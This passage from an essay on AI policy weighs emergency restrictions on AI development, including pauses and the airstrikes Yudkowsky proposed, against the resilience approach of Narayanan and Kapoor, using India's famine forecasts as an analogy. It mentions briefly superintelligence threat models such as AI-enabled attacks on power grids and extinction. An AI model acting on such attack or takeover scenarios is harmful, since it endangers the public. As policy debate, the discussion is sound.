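Advice to defer to institutions can also be terrible. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to people such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, who did great good by defying the authorities. It also quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that general deference might not have improved history. The Peruvian doctors who refused to meet a sterilization quota were right to defy their ministry. The unilateralist's curse is a much better argument against starting to use force than against refusing to take part in it.

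### If there is no time

The strongest objection to all these safeguards is that they take time. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous, so governments have to stop development before anyone trains it. A review that waits for clear evidence could finish too late. Ackerman's work partly supports this objection. He designed his rules for terrorism, which he thought a modern democracy would survive, and he accepted that a government has a stronger case for acting freely when its existence is at stake.

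But several of the safeguards, such as counting harms and refusing to set quotas, cause no delay. A government can also order a pause today and have it expire in 60 days unless the legislature renews it. Other safeguards can be prepared in advance, and the Siracusa Principles require governments to write their emergency procedures before they need them. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for airstrikes as a last resort, so there have been more than three years to study whether they would work.

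Checking a forecast can also be quick. In 1976 an official could have learned in an afternoon that India had ample grain in store. Some people said there was no time to examine the famine forecasts, but there was, and the forecasts were wrong.

These replies work well for measures that can be undone. They are weaker if a government believes that a rival is days from building a superintelligence and that only an airstrike can stop it. Everyone could die if the government is right and waits for other countries to check the evidence, but an attack based on a mistake could start a nuclear war. Because its intelligence agencies could easily be wrong about something so hard to observe, the government should have to convince other governments before attacking, even at the risk of acting too late.

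### Building resilience instead

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would avoid most of these dilemmas by not restricting AI. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations are slow to adopt new tools. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes securing software and other likely targets, requiring companies to report accidents, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders use AI.

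They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. To enforce this, governments would have to watch more and more people as training gets cheaper. If only a few companies could build advanced models, a fault in one model would also affect far more users.

India survived its bad harvests largely through resilience. Grain stores, better seed and Maharashtra's public works protected people whether or not the worst forecasts were right, and they did so without sterilizing anyone. Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would likewise be useful even if superintelligence never arrives.

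Scher and colleagues answer that defence sometimes cannot keep up. Biological weapons may be much easier to make than to stop, and attackers could use a new AI to break into power grids before engineers have secured them. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. Resilience also depends on people surviving the first disaster and learning from it, which they could not do after extinction.

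The dispute is largely about speed. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with several forecasters who wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that if AI that can do almost everything people can arrived that soon, it would not be a normal technology.

The break-in at Hugging Face offers some support to both sides. It shows how much can go wrong before anyone restricts a system, but an outside company's openness helped expose what the developer had missed.
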